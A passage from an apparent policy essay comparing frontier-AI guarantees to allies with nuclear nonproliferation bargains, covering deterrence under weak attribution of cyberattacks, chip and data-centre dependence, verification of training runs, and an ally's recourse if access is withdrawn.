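| Vassal's Wager | Nothing promised | Could vanish | No | Yes | None |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Security more than growth | High | Yes, but intrusive | Yes | Little |

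An ally that forgoes frontier AI needs compensation for lost growth and lost security, and no single promise easily covers both. Access on equal terms could replace most of the growth. Security is harder to guarantee, because the victim of an AI-enabled cyberattack may not be able to show who carried it out. In the earlier deterrence example, a 5 per cent chance of a response that inflicted a loss of 1,000 units gave the attacker an expected loss of 50, enough to protect territory worth 20. If the victim had only a one-in-five chance of identifying the attacker, the chance of a response would fall to 1 per cent and the expected loss to 10, so the attack would go ahead. A cyberattack would also rarely justify so severe a response.

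For this reason, a useful protection guarantee would probably consist more of practical help than of threats. This help could include early warnings, software repairs and access to the AI models needed to find new flaws. An ally that lost access to those models would then lose much of its protection.

An American data centre in Germany would be a weaker commitment than American soldiers were, because the US government could order its owner to stop serving Germans while it kept serving Americans. American dependence on chips made by allies is a stronger tie, but American governments are already paying to move chip production to the United States.

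For now, inspectors could probably find a large training run because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but this would become harder as training methods improved. Allies would also need to detect cheating by the guarantor, which could nominally keep its promise while giving them a slower or weaker version of a model. They might not notice until an attacker used the full version. Equal access would therefore require independent testing of what each customer receives.

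Punishment matched the outcomes of the nuclear cases best, but it looks less reliable for AI. If an expelled state can download a seven-month-old model, it loses its place at the frontier but keeps most of the everyday benefits. Cutting off its chips would hurt more, especially if it was trying to train its own model, but it might still turn to China for both chips and models. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually worked together to restrain states that wanted nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China now compete to supply AI to the same customers.

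AI differs most from nuclear technology in the recourse available to an ally that has forgone it. Japan can keep a nuclear weapons option with little upkeep because its plutonium will still be usable in twenty years, but the ability to build frontier AI declines quickly without continued work. If task length doubled every four months, as in the example, a team that stopped work for two years would come back to leading models that handled tasks 64 times as long. An ally could preserve some ability by keeping engineers and chips working on smaller models, but it would soon lose that ability if it stopped entirely.

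An ally should ask for recourse against losing access at the start, while it still has something to trade. Models that run on its own chips and that the supplier cannot withdraw would help most, followed by a long notice period and the right to keep training models below the frontier. The United States would give up some of its power to punish an ally that cheats. It made a similar concession when it let Japan reprocess spent fuel to extract plutonium, and Japan has not built nuclear weapons.
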